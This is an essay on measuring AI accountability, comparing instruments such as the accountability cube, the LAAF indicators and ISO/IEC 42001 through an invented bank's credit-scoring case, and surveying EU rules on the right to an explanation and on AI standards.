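*The Accountability Cube* (Brandsma and Schillemans, 2013) presents a way to measure how intensively people hold one another to account in practice, which earlier work had mostly neglected in favour of definitions and game theory. The cube's three dimensions follow Bovens's definition of accountability. Information is what the actor tells the forum about its conduct. Discussion covers the forum's questions and the actor's attempts to explain and justify itself. Consequences are the forum's means of punishing,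 correcting or rewarding the actor. An assessor rates a relationship from low to high on each dimension, and the three ratings determine its position in the cube.

One rating can rise without the others. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that an actor can give a more detailed account without facing a longer debate or a more serious sanction. For example, a bank could send its regulator thousands of pages and never receive a question about them.

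Brandsma and Schillemans first applied the cube to Dutch and Danish civil servants who sit on committees that advise on executive measures drafted by the European Commission. *Controlling Comitology*, a book about these committees, describes them as part of a "backstage" that the public hardly sees. The civil servants' superiors at home are supposed to hold them to account for their work on the committees.

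Brandsma (2010), in *Accounting for input in comitology committees*, had already surveyed and interviewed such superiors in both countries. They could generally punish or reward the officials under them, but they did not actively process information about the committees and seldom discussed what the officials had contributed. On the cube, they would rate high on consequences and low on discussion. Anyone who checked only their formal powers would have thought the arrangement was working.

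Fraussen, Albareda and colleagues (2021) used the same three dimensions in *A matter of information, discussion and consequences?*, a survey of how far the leaders of interest groups active in the EU answer to their members. They measured information by what a group publishes, such as annual plans and newsletters, discussion by members' formal opportunities to debate policy positions and lobbying strategy, and consequences by members' say in how the group is run. Business groups did more on discussion and consequences, while citizen groups concentrated on information, so neither type was simply more accountable.

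The survey also shows how hard the dimensions are to measure. Fraussen and colleagues acknowledge that groups publish material for other reasons, such as recruiting members. The right to dismiss a leader also does not show whether members would ever use it.

In *Account-holding intensity*, Leidorf-Tidå and Brandsma (2025) argue that most measures count a forum's powers or how often it uses them, but neglect how well it uses them. They propose measuring both frequency and diligence. For example, a board that approves a report every month without reading it is frequent but not diligent. They tried out the measure in a survey and interviews about the bodies that oversee EU agencies. Leidorf-Tidå and de Boer (2023) had earlier used it to examine six of those bodies in *Account-Holding Intensity in the EU Accountability Landscape*.

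These studies are about people and institutions, but an assessor could also apply the three dimensions to a bank that uses AI. The assessor would have to rate the bank separately for each forum, because the bank may fully inform its regulator while telling applicants almost nothing.

Florian Cech's A3 framework covers similar aspects of accountability for algorithmic systems. It has four parts: requesting information, giving an account, imposing consequences and effective change. The last part covers a case the cube could miss, in which a bank pays a regulator's fine but keeps using the same model. Earlier, in 2019, Tagiou and others proposed a software-supported framework for assessing algorithmic accountability.

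Neither the cube nor the intensity measure shows how much accountability is enough. Bovens and colleagues note that critics complain of accountability "overloads" as well as deficits, and they use their own instrument to assess arrangements against three views of what accountability should achieve. A credit department that spends half its time answering overlapping inquiries would score well on the cube but might make worse loans.

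### Checking an organisation's procedures

Most instruments designed for AI start with the organisation rather than the accountability relation. Xia and colleagues built their instrument because existing collections of AI metrics mostly measured models. Of the four earlier schemes they compared, only AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, covered accountability.

One catalogue of accountability metrics has eleven process metrics, which record whether an organisation carries out particular activities. Its resource metrics cover the laws, guidelines and tools the organisation can use, and its product metrics cover the resulting documents and system features.

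| Part of accountability | Process metrics | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Defined roles, a governance committee, a stated tolerance for risk, staff training, assessment of staff and organisational capability | Job descriptions, committee policies, training certificates |
| Auditability | Records of where the data came from, how the model was developed and how the whole system runs, plus regular audits | Version histories, logs, audit reports |
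| Redressability | Incident reporting and response, built-in redundancy | Incident records, a feedback form, backup components |

Xia and colleagues drew these metrics from 40 academic studies and 24 other publications, such as government frameworks and company templates. One author sorted the material and three others reviewed the results. Most metrics have yes-or-no answers, but each comes with considerations for judging quality. For example, a governance committee should include senior leaders and people from several disciplines. Xia and colleagues call the catalogue an initial step towards something more sophisticated.

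Yes-or-no answers are quick to check and compare, but they hide important differences. If the question is whether a committee exists, one that only meets once a year gets the same "yes" as one that blocks unsafe launches. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that a committee may meet regularly with no record that it ever changed a decision to deploy a system.

The catalogue also gives more weight to preparation than to redress. Nine of the eleven metrics concern responsibility or auditability. The other two are built-in redundancy and incident reporting. Redundancy helps a system keep working when a component fails, but it does little for someone the bank has wrongly refused. Incident reporting is the only metric that gives that person a way to report the problem.

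Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) find in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* that technical requirements such as robustness can rely on established metrics and tests, while human-centred ones often need more nuanced approaches. ALTAI, the European expert group's checklist, includes questions about redress for people a system may harm, but the organisation fills it in itself. If a bank's staff tick the box for redress because the website lists a complaints address, the checklist gives no outsider a chance to object. It is therefore more useful for helping willing staff find what they have forgotten than as proof for anyone else.

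### What a certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard that sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI. Its controls cover subjects including impact assessment, data, transparency and supplier relations. An independent certification body, working under a national accreditation scheme, can certify that an organisation conforms to the standard.

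A certificate is better evidence than a completed checklist because someone else has examined the organisation. It suggests that the bank has assigned roles and keeps records, both of which it needs to answer a regulator's questions. But an organisation can have a certified management system without being accountable, given how accountability is defined.

The certifier examines how the bank manages its AI. It does not decide whether the bank was right to refuse a particular applicant, and she cannot use the certification audit to question the bank. The certifier is a limited forum that tests whether the bank conforms to the standard, and its main sanction is to refuse or withdraw the certificate. If the bank has a complaints procedure and follows it, the certifier may be satisfied even though the procedure almost never changes a decision.

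There is also little evidence so far on what certification achieves. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, and evidence about its adoption is still limited. They rate organisational measures such as committees and management systems as moderately mature because other fields have long used them, but find few evaluations specific to AI.

### Counting what happens in use

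Chaturvedi and colleagues propose indicators that an organisation could track while its system is running. Their framework, LAAF, divides an application built on a large language model into four layers, from the model to the institution that deploys it. They also adapt the layers to specific sectors, including finance.

| Layer | Indicators | Concerns in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its origins | Completeness of disclosures about the model and its training | Fair lending in the training data |
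| Application | Share of outputs with citations and uncertainty estimates | Discriminatory features, leaks of data |
| Human review | Override rate, review time, justification for the type of review | A credit officer who knows the rules on explaining refusals |
| Governance and redress | Share of incidents closed, completion of audit cycles | Staff for credit risk, fair lending and consumer protection |

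Chaturvedi and colleagues list eight public resources for evaluating language models, covering hallucination, factual accuracy, bias and security. All eight assess what a model produces, so measures of whether human review has any substance and whether an organisation learns from incidents would fill a gap.

The indicators have no set passing thresholds, and several are ambiguous. A low override rate may mean that the system is nearly always right or that reviewers approve whatever it proposes. Long review times could reflect careful work or a confusing screen. An organisation can mark an incident as closed when it has fixed the cause or when it has only filed the complaint.

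The first two layers have a different weakness. As Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, a document about a model records what its makers intended, and the deployed system may have changed since. A log records that the system produced an output but doesn't show whether the output was correct. For example, the bank could attach a source to every fact about an applicant even if the credit record it used belonged to someone else.

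Chaturvedi and colleagues recognize most of these problems. They distinguish ceremonial review, where someone signs off, from substantive review, where someone examines the evidence and reasoning. They write that no instrument yet exists for judging whether review meaningfully alters a system's outputs. Researchers also rarely measure override rates in real deployments, so there is little to compare a bank's figure with.

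Chaturvedi and colleagues compared LAAF with 14 other frameworks and found no report that any of them, including LAAF, had been validated in deployment. As an easier first step, they suggest taking documented failures and working out which layer would have caught each one. This could expose an obviously useless layer, but published accounts of a failure cannot prove what a layer would have caught.

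### Twenty diagnostic questions

Nguyen and colleagues designed their questions to find conditions under which nobody can be held accountable. The table paraphrases all 20 questions and simplifies the names of the nine categories they fall under.

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Network of actors | Is a specific person accountable? Is it clear which organisation is? Can accountability survive chains of models, data or agents? Do the rules apply equally to powerful companies? |
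| Sanctions | Is the actor a legal person? Is the AI system enough like a natural person to bear accountability? Has anyone examined the assumption that nobody can sanction it? |
| Regulation | Are the legal requirements clear? Do the people who build or run the system engage with them? |
| Ambiguity | Can anyone explain a specific output? Can anyone trace a harm to a decision, a data source or a person? |
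| Moral capacity | Can the system understand, experience or learn from consequences? |
| Time | Can human oversight keep up? Will the arrangements still work once the system changes or passes to someone else? |
| Displacement | Does accountability stay with the responsible actor? Do people use their own judgement? Can users tell the system from a human? Can the person formally responsible intervene? |
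| Rhetoric | Do people still expect accountability, or has someone argued that the system is too complex to govern? |
| Economics | Does accountability withstand pressure to produce, cut costs or protect revenue? |

A "no" generally means the condition is present. Practitioners, regulators or auditors can assess a system before any harm has occurred, using system documentation, design specifications and governance materials. Nguyen and colleagues intend the questions as starting points for a closer look. When they found no sign of a condition in OpenClaw, they recorded it as "not detected" rather than absent, because they had only three public sources.

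Nguyen and colleagues also considered 13 possible links between the categories and kept the eight that were supported by at least three passages in their material. These links can guide an assessor from one problem to the next. For example, commercial secrecy makes a system harder to understand, which makes it harder for overseers to keep up.

Adding up the answers would be misleading, because even an excellently run bank would do badly on the two questions about the AI system's own capacities. The questions are more useful for locating a fault than for ranking organisations. They also leave out the forum, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, so an assessor can use them to establish that somebody is available to answer, but not to whom.

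Nguyen and colleagues have tried the questions only on OpenClaw. They name credit scoring as one area in which to test whether the instrument also works under stricter rules.

### The loan system assessed

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the bank's AI system, bought from a supplier, assesses 20,000 loan applications in a year and proposes refusing 6,000. A credit officer reviews each proposed refusal, spending 40 seconds on average, and overrides 30 of them. The other 5,970 applicants get a letter with their score and one reason, and 300 of them complain. By the end of the year the bank has closed 285 of the complaints, 240 with a form letter and 45 with an individual reply. It has reversed nine refusals.

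The bank is certified under ISO/IEC 42001 and can answer yes to all eleven of Xia and colleagues' process metrics. Its position on the cube depends on which forum it is accountable to.

| Forum | Information | Discussion | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Medium: a monthly report on defaults and costs | High: they question the head of lending every month | High: they can scrap the system |
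| Regulator | High: access to every file | Low: one short visit in three years | High: it can fine the bank |
| Refused applicants | Low: a score and one reason | Low: 45 individual replies to 300 complaints | Low: nine refusals reversed |

Much like the superiors in the Dutch and Danish ministries, the regulator can punish but rarely asks questions. The directors have high ratings, but they ask only about defaults and costs. Their ratings don't reflect this gap because the cube measures how intensively a forum holds the bank to account, not whether it asks about fairness.

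The LAAF indicators give a more flattering picture.

| Indicator | The bank's result |
|---|---|
| Disclosures about the model and its training | 18 of the 20 items the bank requested, or 90 percent |
| Outputs with citations and uncertainty estimates | 98 percent |
| Override rate | 30 of 6,000, or 0.5 percent |
| Average review time | 40 seconds |
| Justification for the type of review | Written down |
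| Incidents closed, counting each complaint as one | 285 of 300, or 95 percent |
| Audit cycles completed | 4 of 4 |

The two methods differ most clearly on complaints, although both use the same complaints file. According to LAAF's indicator, the bank dealt with 95 percent of them. The cube rates discussion with applicants as low because only 15 percent received an individual reply and 3 percent got a different decision. If the bank sent form letters to the 15 people whose complaints it has not dealt with, its closure rate would rise to 100 percent without making any applicant better off.

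The review figures are harder to interpret. The bank's officers spend 40 seconds on each of 6,000 proposed refusals, or about 67 hours a year, which seems very little. They override 0.5 percent of these refusals, or 30, but that rate does not show what share of the errors they catch. Assuming every override corrected a mistake, the officers caught three-quarters of the errors if 40 of the proposed refusals were wrong, but only one in eight if 240 were wrong. Finding out how many were wrong would require re-examining all 6,000.

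The bank could find out more by slipping applications with known mistakes into the officers' queue and counting how many they catch. This would directly test whether the review catches mistakes, at least of the kinds the bank planted.

The next table applies six of the 20 questions to the bank. The bank does well on two of them. A third concerns the officers' judgement, on which the review times had already cast doubt. The answers to the other three reveal problems that did not show up in the cube or the LAAF indicators.

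| Question | Answer for the bank |
|---|---|
| Is a specific person accountable? | Yes, the head of lending |
| Can that person intervene? | No, only the supplier can change the model and only the directors can suspend it |
| Can anyone explain a specific output? | Yes, the model is simple enough for staff to trace a score |
| Do people use their own judgement? | Doubtful, at 40 seconds a case |
| Will the arrangements survive changes to the system? | No, the supplier updates the model monthly and the bank audits it quarterly |
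| Does accountability stay with the responsible actor? | No, the form letter refers applicants to the supplier |

The second answer is the most serious because the head of lending cannot correct a faulty model or stop using it, even though the bank gets credit under Xia and colleagues' catalogue for defining who is responsible. The head of lending could end up in the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a model they don't control. The monthly updates also make the perfect audit record less reliable, since a faulty version could be introduced and replaced between two audits.

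None of these results shows whether the model treats applicants from different districts equally. The bank could improve its results on every instrument and still discriminate, although someone could then more easily find out and make it stop.

The three instruments work best together, starting with the cube, because the bank's position looks so different to each forum. The LAAF figures can then provide evidence for particular ratings, and the 20 questions can help explain why a rating is low. The obvious next steps for the regulator would be to read a sample of the 240 complaints that got a form letter and to ask who can suspend the system. It would have had no reason to do either based on the certificate and the eleven "yes" answers.

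How to combine such results into one score and why researchers have not settled on one instrument are separate questions. The table compares the main instruments by what they score, who does the scoring, what evidence they use and how much testing they have had.

| Instrument | What it scores | Who scores it | Evidence used | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability cube | Information, discussion and consequences between an actor and a forum | Researchers | Surveys and interviews | Applied to Dutch and Danish civil servants; similar dimensions applied to EU interest groups |
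| Account-holding intensity | How often and how diligently a forum holds an actor to account | Researchers | Surveys and interviews | Applied to bodies overseeing EU agencies |
| Metrics of Xia and colleagues | Whether an organisation has eleven processes in place | The organisation or an auditor | Policies, certificates, logs and audit reports | Derived from a review of 64 publications |
| LAAF indicators | Disclosure, documented outputs, human review and handling of incidents | Mainly the deployer | Logs, review records and incident records | Not validated in deployment |
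| Questions of Nguyen and colleagues | Conditions that leave nobody able to answer | Practitioners, regulators or auditors | Documentation, design specifications and governance materials | Tried on one system, OpenClaw |
| ALTAI | Seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including accountability | The organisation itself | Its own answers | Revised after a trial with more than 350 stakeholders |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether an AI management system conforms to the standard | An independent certification body | Documents and an audit of the management system | Accredited certification since 2024–2025, with little evidence of its effects |

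## Why has no method been agreed?

AI researchers have proposed many measures, but very few concern accountability. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of how well AI systems live up to eleven ethical principles, drawn from 257 computing papers published up to 2023.

| Principle | Measures | Share of the 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4 percent |
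| Transparency | 167 | 21.1 percent |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2 percent |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6 percent |
| The other seven together | 79 | About 10 percent |

The numbers add up to more than 791 because some measures count towards more than one principle. Accountability is not on the list. The closest principle is responsibility, one of the seven at the bottom. Sustainability accounts for 17 of the 79 measures for those seven, which leaves about 60 for responsibility and the other five. Even if nearly all of the 60 were for responsibility, it would still have fewer measures than trust.

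Some measures classified under responsibility have little to do with it. *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two formulas from a paper on image classifiers. Both calculate how far apart two statistical distributions are, which can reveal that a classifier's new images no longer resemble those it was trained on. This is useful, but the result would be the same whether or not anyone had to answer for the classifier's mistakes. The formulas therefore lack construct validity as measures of responsibility, meaning that they do not measure the concept they are supposed to measure.

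More recent work has not filled the gap. None of the eight benchmarks listed by Chaturvedi and colleagues tests oversight, governance or redress. Their review also found that methods become less mature the further they are from the model, while legal requirements become more specific. For example, engineers have good tools for detecting false statements, but legal requirements are most specific about human oversight and monitoring after release, where there is the least evidence about what works.

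### The same model at two banks

Suppose two banks buy the same credit-scoring model. The first answers applicants' questions, lets its credit officers overturn refusals and stops using the model when a regulator finds a fault. The second sends form letters and keeps using the model despite the fault. Any test of the model alone gives both banks the same result, because the difference is in how each bank treats the people entitled to question it.

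Researchers can run a benchmark on hundreds of models, but to assess accountability they have to study each bank separately, along with each of its relationships with applicants, regulators and directors. This probably helps explain why few of the 791 measures cover a whole system. More than half assess the model and over 40 percent assess its output, with some doing both. Most of those that do cover a whole system are about its environmental impact.

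Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. None of the papers they reviewed discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring. A bank's accountability can change even if its model does not, for instance when a new manager stops replying to complaints.

### Why the parts do not add up

An assessor who has rated each part of accountability still has to combine the ratings. Suppose Bank A scores 9 out of 10 for information, 1 for discussion and 0 for consequences, while Bank B scores 3 for each.

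| | Information | Discussion | Consequences | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Bank B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 27 |

Bank A scores higher when the parts are averaged, and Bank B when they are multiplied. Averaging lets a bank make up for a lack of consequences by publishing more documents. Multiplying makes every part necessary, which is closer to Bovens's definition and to Chaturvedi and colleagues' view that a system can do well on one or two dimensions and still be unaccountable overall. But it also gives a bank with scores of 9, 9 and 0 the same result as one with three zeros, although the first lacks only a regulator with the power to fine it.

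The numbers are also doubtful. Assessors who use the accountability cube rate each part from low to high, but the step from low to medium may not be as big as the step from medium to high. If the ratings count as 1, 2 and 3 and are added up, a bank rated high, low and low ties with one rated medium, medium and low, at 5 points each. If "high" counts as 9 instead, the first bank scores 11 and the second still scores 5.

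Combining the ratings from different forums hides even more. The invented bank in the previous section had high ratings with its directors, mixed ratings with its regulator and only low ratings with refused applicants. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, its averages are 2.7, 2.3 and 1.0, and its overall average is exactly 2. A report could truthfully rate the bank "medium" on accountability even though it got the lowest possible rating with the people it refused. Giving applicants more weight would change the result, but statistics cannot determine how much an applicant's claim to an answer should count compared with a director's.

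An assessor could avoid combining the ratings by setting a minimum for each part. That requires choosing the minimums, which researchers have rarely done even for better-studied principles. Only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9 percent) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave a criterion discussed where to set the threshold.

A familiar rule of thumb for fairness is that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the most advantaged group. A bank that approved 60 percent of applicants from one district and 45 percent from another would fail, because 45 is 75 percent of 60. Accountability has no similarly familiar rule for how many complaints should receive an individual reply.

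### Nothing to check the score against

A bank can check its credit model by waiting to see which borrowers default. It is much less clear how to confirm that a bank with a high accountability score is accountable.

The obvious measures of accountability are ambiguous. Complaints may rise because a bank is treating applicants worse or because it has made complaining easier. A low override rate is also ambiguous, and the rate would be even less informative if it became a target. If a regulator expected officers to override 5 percent of refusals, the bank could meet the target by approving a few borderline applicants at random.

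Asking people whether they feel the bank is accountable would not show whether it is. An applicant might be satisfied with a polite but wrong explanation, or angry about a refusal that the bank has properly justified. About 17 percent of the 791 measures rely on users' reports of their own perceptions, and Rismani and colleagues found it hard to tell which harms these measures indicate.

Developers of tools for responsible AI, such as checklists and documentation templates, have the same difficulty. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 tools. Most of the evaluations assessed whether people found a tool easy to use, often in small laboratory studies, rather than whether it changed how they developed AI. Berman and colleagues warn that suitable outcome measures may not yet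 exist for many of the tools' goals.

Some suggest learning from education, where a US government clearinghouse reviews the evidence on whether new curricula and other interventions work. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Schools can at least use exam results, although these are disputed, whereas people disagree about what AI accountability is meant to achieve.

A partial test is still possible. Researchers could score a large number of banks, have independent experts re-examine a random sample of each bank's refusals, and see whether the banks with higher scores had corrected more of their mistakes. This would test whether the score predicts correction, but not whether it predicts everything else people want from accountability. It would be expensive, and the banks would have to open their files.

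### Who has the evidence and who knows the criteria

The bank being assessed holds most of the evidence, including its logs, complaints and review times, so a bank that records every mistake may look worse than one that records hardly any. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the opposite bias, since it gives higher scores to companies that volunteer information. Both kinds of score partly reflect how an organisation keeps or shares its records.

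Sometimes the bank does not have the evidence either. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a company using someone else's model typically cannot force the provider to announce changes to the model, and they say accountability most often fails at the boundary between the two companies. Auditors may also have trouble getting this information, depending on their access.

Nguyen and colleagues found that people who build and run AI systems are sometimes unaware of the standards that apply to them. Those who look for guidance often find it vague. Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that the literature calls for a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person should review, when, with what information, or with what authority to overrule the system. A credit officer who spends 40 seconds on each application could reasonably claim to follow such guidance.

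Practitioners also distrust many of the instruments they know. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) asked 12 practitioners about publicly available instruments for measuring representational harms, such as stereotyping, by systems built on language models, and 11 raised doubts about the instruments' validity. Researchers have paid far more attention to those harms than to accountability, so practitioners are unlikely to have more trust in instruments for accountability.

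Official standards could make the criteria clearer, but outsiders have struggled to follow their development. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reports that all ongoing standardisation projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. The public could comment on one important draft in early 2026, while DIN (2026), the German standards body, listed it at prices from €149.80. The European Ombudsman has also dealt with a complaint about this process. The complainant asked the European Commission about the transparency rules for the standards bodies and the range of experts on the committee writing the AI standards.

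### Where Europe's standards have got to

The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards to turn broad legal duties into technical requirements. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if the standard reflects the law accurately, submits a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

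The standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

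The European Union then postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change and has been in force since 27 July 2026, cites the delayed standards as one reason why complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected.

The first standard is now available. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. It sets requirements for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader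 set of standards and not specific to any sector.

EN 18286 is the closest thing this field has to an agreed method, but it does not measure accountability. *EN 18286 and EU AI Act Webinar* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, explains that the standard follows Article 17 of the AI Act and is mainly for providers of high-risk systems. Article 17 requires an "accountability framework", meaning one that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. In the loan case, the standard would mainly concern the company that supplied the scoring system. It could help a regulator find out who at the supplier approved the training data, but not whether the bank answers its applicants.

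ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, nevertheless supports EN 18286. One reason it gives, in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, is that the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that someone can verify. This is an improvement on a company's promise to behave responsibly, although verifying a process does not verify its results.

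### Should there be a common measure?

Supporters of common measures argue that, without such measures, each organisation can choose the indicator that makes it look best. The invented bank could advertise its 95 percent closure rate for complaints and leave out how few people got an individual reply. A regulator comparing ten banks would then have ten sets of figures that measured different things.

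*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out priorities for AI safety research, following a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. One priority is to work out how to turn research findings into evaluation protocols that different organisations can share. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) notes that metrics are often missing from discussions of AI policy. It calls for researchers, policymakers and AI users to decide together which metrics belong in regulation, and to audit the existing ones.

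One objection to a common score is that it would encourage box-ticking. Chaturvedi and colleagues call documentation "the cheapest mechanism and the easiest to mistake for accountability", so a bank that wants a higher score will probably start with documentation. Berman and colleagues cite research showing that companies can use impact assessments, which are supposed to expose the risks of their systems, to further their own interests.

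Supporters of a common measure can reply that companies already meet requirements only on paper, and that without such a measure they also choose the requirements. Better measures would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. A bank can quickly set up a committee, but if an outside assessor adds applications with known errors to the queue, the bank's officers have to find them.

Another objection is that a single score would hide differences between sectors. A hospital patient may need someone to intervene within minutes, while someone refused a loan may care more about getting specific reasons and a chance to correct their credit record. Kowald and colleagues argue that assessments of human-centred requirements have to consider ethical, legal and cultural factors, which would be hard to capture in a universal formula.

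LAAF gives every sector the same structure but different contents. This does not settle how strict the standard should be, or whether a hospital and a bank with the same score are equally accountable. Few people need to compare hospitals with banks, since a banking regulator compares banks with other banks.

Standardising too early could also make a bad measure permanent. Researchers have worked on fairness much longer than on accountability, yet fairness metrics still have serious faults. Rampisela and colleagues studied metrics for recommender systems, which suggest things such as jobs or articles, and found that some fail because they divide by zero. Others cannot reach the ends of their scales. If a metric is supposed to run from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair) but can only produce values between 0.3 and 0.6, a score of 0.5 looks middling but is towards the unfair end. Some metrics give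 scores close to 0 even when a system is unfair. Song and colleagues also warn that simple choices in experimental design can produce very different results when researchers assess an AI system's values.

The objections to a single score are convincing, but they are much weaker against requiring every bank to report the same basic figures. If every bank reported complaints and replies in the same way, people could compare banks without anyone having to decide how many points a reply is worth.

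In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, the American privacy group EPIC summarises guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, on risks that nobody can yet measure well. NIST recommends that organisations document which risks they will not measure and justify leaving them out. The bank, for example, would have to admit that it does not know how many mistakes its credit officers miss. That admission would be more useful to a regulator than a made-up number, because it would give the regulator an obvious question to ask.

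### What the proposals have in common

The main proposals differ but overlap enough to suggest a minimum set of things to report. The table compares the accountability cube, Novelli and colleagues' seven features, Xia and colleagues' metrics, the LAAF framework and Nguyen and colleagues' questions. The last column uses the invented bank from the previous section.

| What to report | Proposals that include it | Example for the bank |
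|---|---|---|
| Who has to answer | Novelli, Xia, LAAF, Nguyen | The head of lending |
| Who is entitled to an answer | Cube, Novelli, Xia, LAAF | Directors, the regulator and refused applicants, listed separately |
| The standard for judging the conduct | Novelli, Xia, LAAF | Equal treatment of applicants from different districts |
| Whether records allow someone to reconstruct a decision | Xia, LAAF, Nguyen | The share of sampled refusals that an outsider can trace from application to letter |
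| Whether questions get answers | Cube, Novelli, LAAF | 45 individual replies to 300 complaints |
| Who can intervene | LAAF, Nguyen | Only the directors can suspend the model |
| What happens after a failure | Cube, Novelli, Xia, LAAF | Nine refusals reversed, and any changes made to the model |

The proposals agree less than the table suggests, because some of these items mean different things in different proposals. Xia and colleagues count a working incident-reporting procedure towards redress, whereas an assessor using the cube would check whether the forum can impose consequences. Reporting what happened in actual cases would satisfy both.

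A regulator could ask every bank for these seven items without waiting for researchers to agree on a formula. Each bank could supply most of them from its existing files, but an outsider would need access to those files to check the answers.

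## Who can demand answers from AI companies, and what must they be shown?

An outsider who wants to check a company's answers against its files needs either the company's permission or a legal right. In early December 2026, those rights differed sharply between Europe and the United States. European law gives the refused loan applicant a right to an explanation, and will eventually require both the bank and its supplier to keep detailed records. The newest American laws give her almost no help, because they cover only the companies that develop the most capable models and deal mainly with the risk of a catastrophe.

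### The applicant's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank can still make such a decision about an applicant when a contract requires it, a law allows it or she explicitly consents. It must then generally let her express her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Article 15 lets her ask whether the bank made such a decision about her and get meaningful information about the logic involved. The bank normally has a month to reply.

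The word "solely" seems to let a lender avoid the rule by buying a score from a credit bureau and having an employee sign the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The invented bank, whose officers accept 99.5 percent of the refusals its system proposes, would therefore find it hard to argue that a person really decides.

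In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the court explained what the applicant can demand. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing too weak. The customer wanted to know how the company had reached that result. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain, and the customer and the company then disagreed about whether it had.

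The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because the customer could not follow it. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that four years of credit history instead of two would have put her above the cut-off. The ruling makes it hard to defend the older view that a bank could send every applicant the same general description of its system.

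Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's to decide what to disclose.

If a company refuses to comply, the data protection authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The applicant can also claim compensation for any damage. But she learns only how the bank used her own data, so she can't tell whether the model treats people from her district worse. The bank also chooses which changes in her data to describe, so it could truthfully tell her that a better credit history would have helped and leave out that a different postcode would have helped just as much.

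### The records that the AI Act will require

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider must write technical documentation before selling such a system and keep it for ten years. It must also design the system to log events automatically and to allow effective human oversight. A bank that deploys the system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. Before using the system, the bank will also have to assess how it may affect people's rights.

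After a serious incident, the provider must report to a national supervisory authority, usually within 15 days of learning about it. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a scoring model that unlawfully discriminated could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt. The authority can demand the documentation and logs, and in some circumstances the source code. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

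Article 86 gives the applicant a further right to an explanation from the bank, covering the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a credit officer makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. However, the Act lets the provider of a credit-scoring system assess its own compliance, so no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale, which makes inspections after the sale important.

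None of this helps the applicant yet, because a regulation called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Chaturvedi and colleagues state that the duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the postponement took effect six days before that date. Their comparison of accountability methods with the Act is still a useful guide to what companies will have to do. The applicant will probably have to wait for Article 86 too, since it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

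### General-purpose models in Europe

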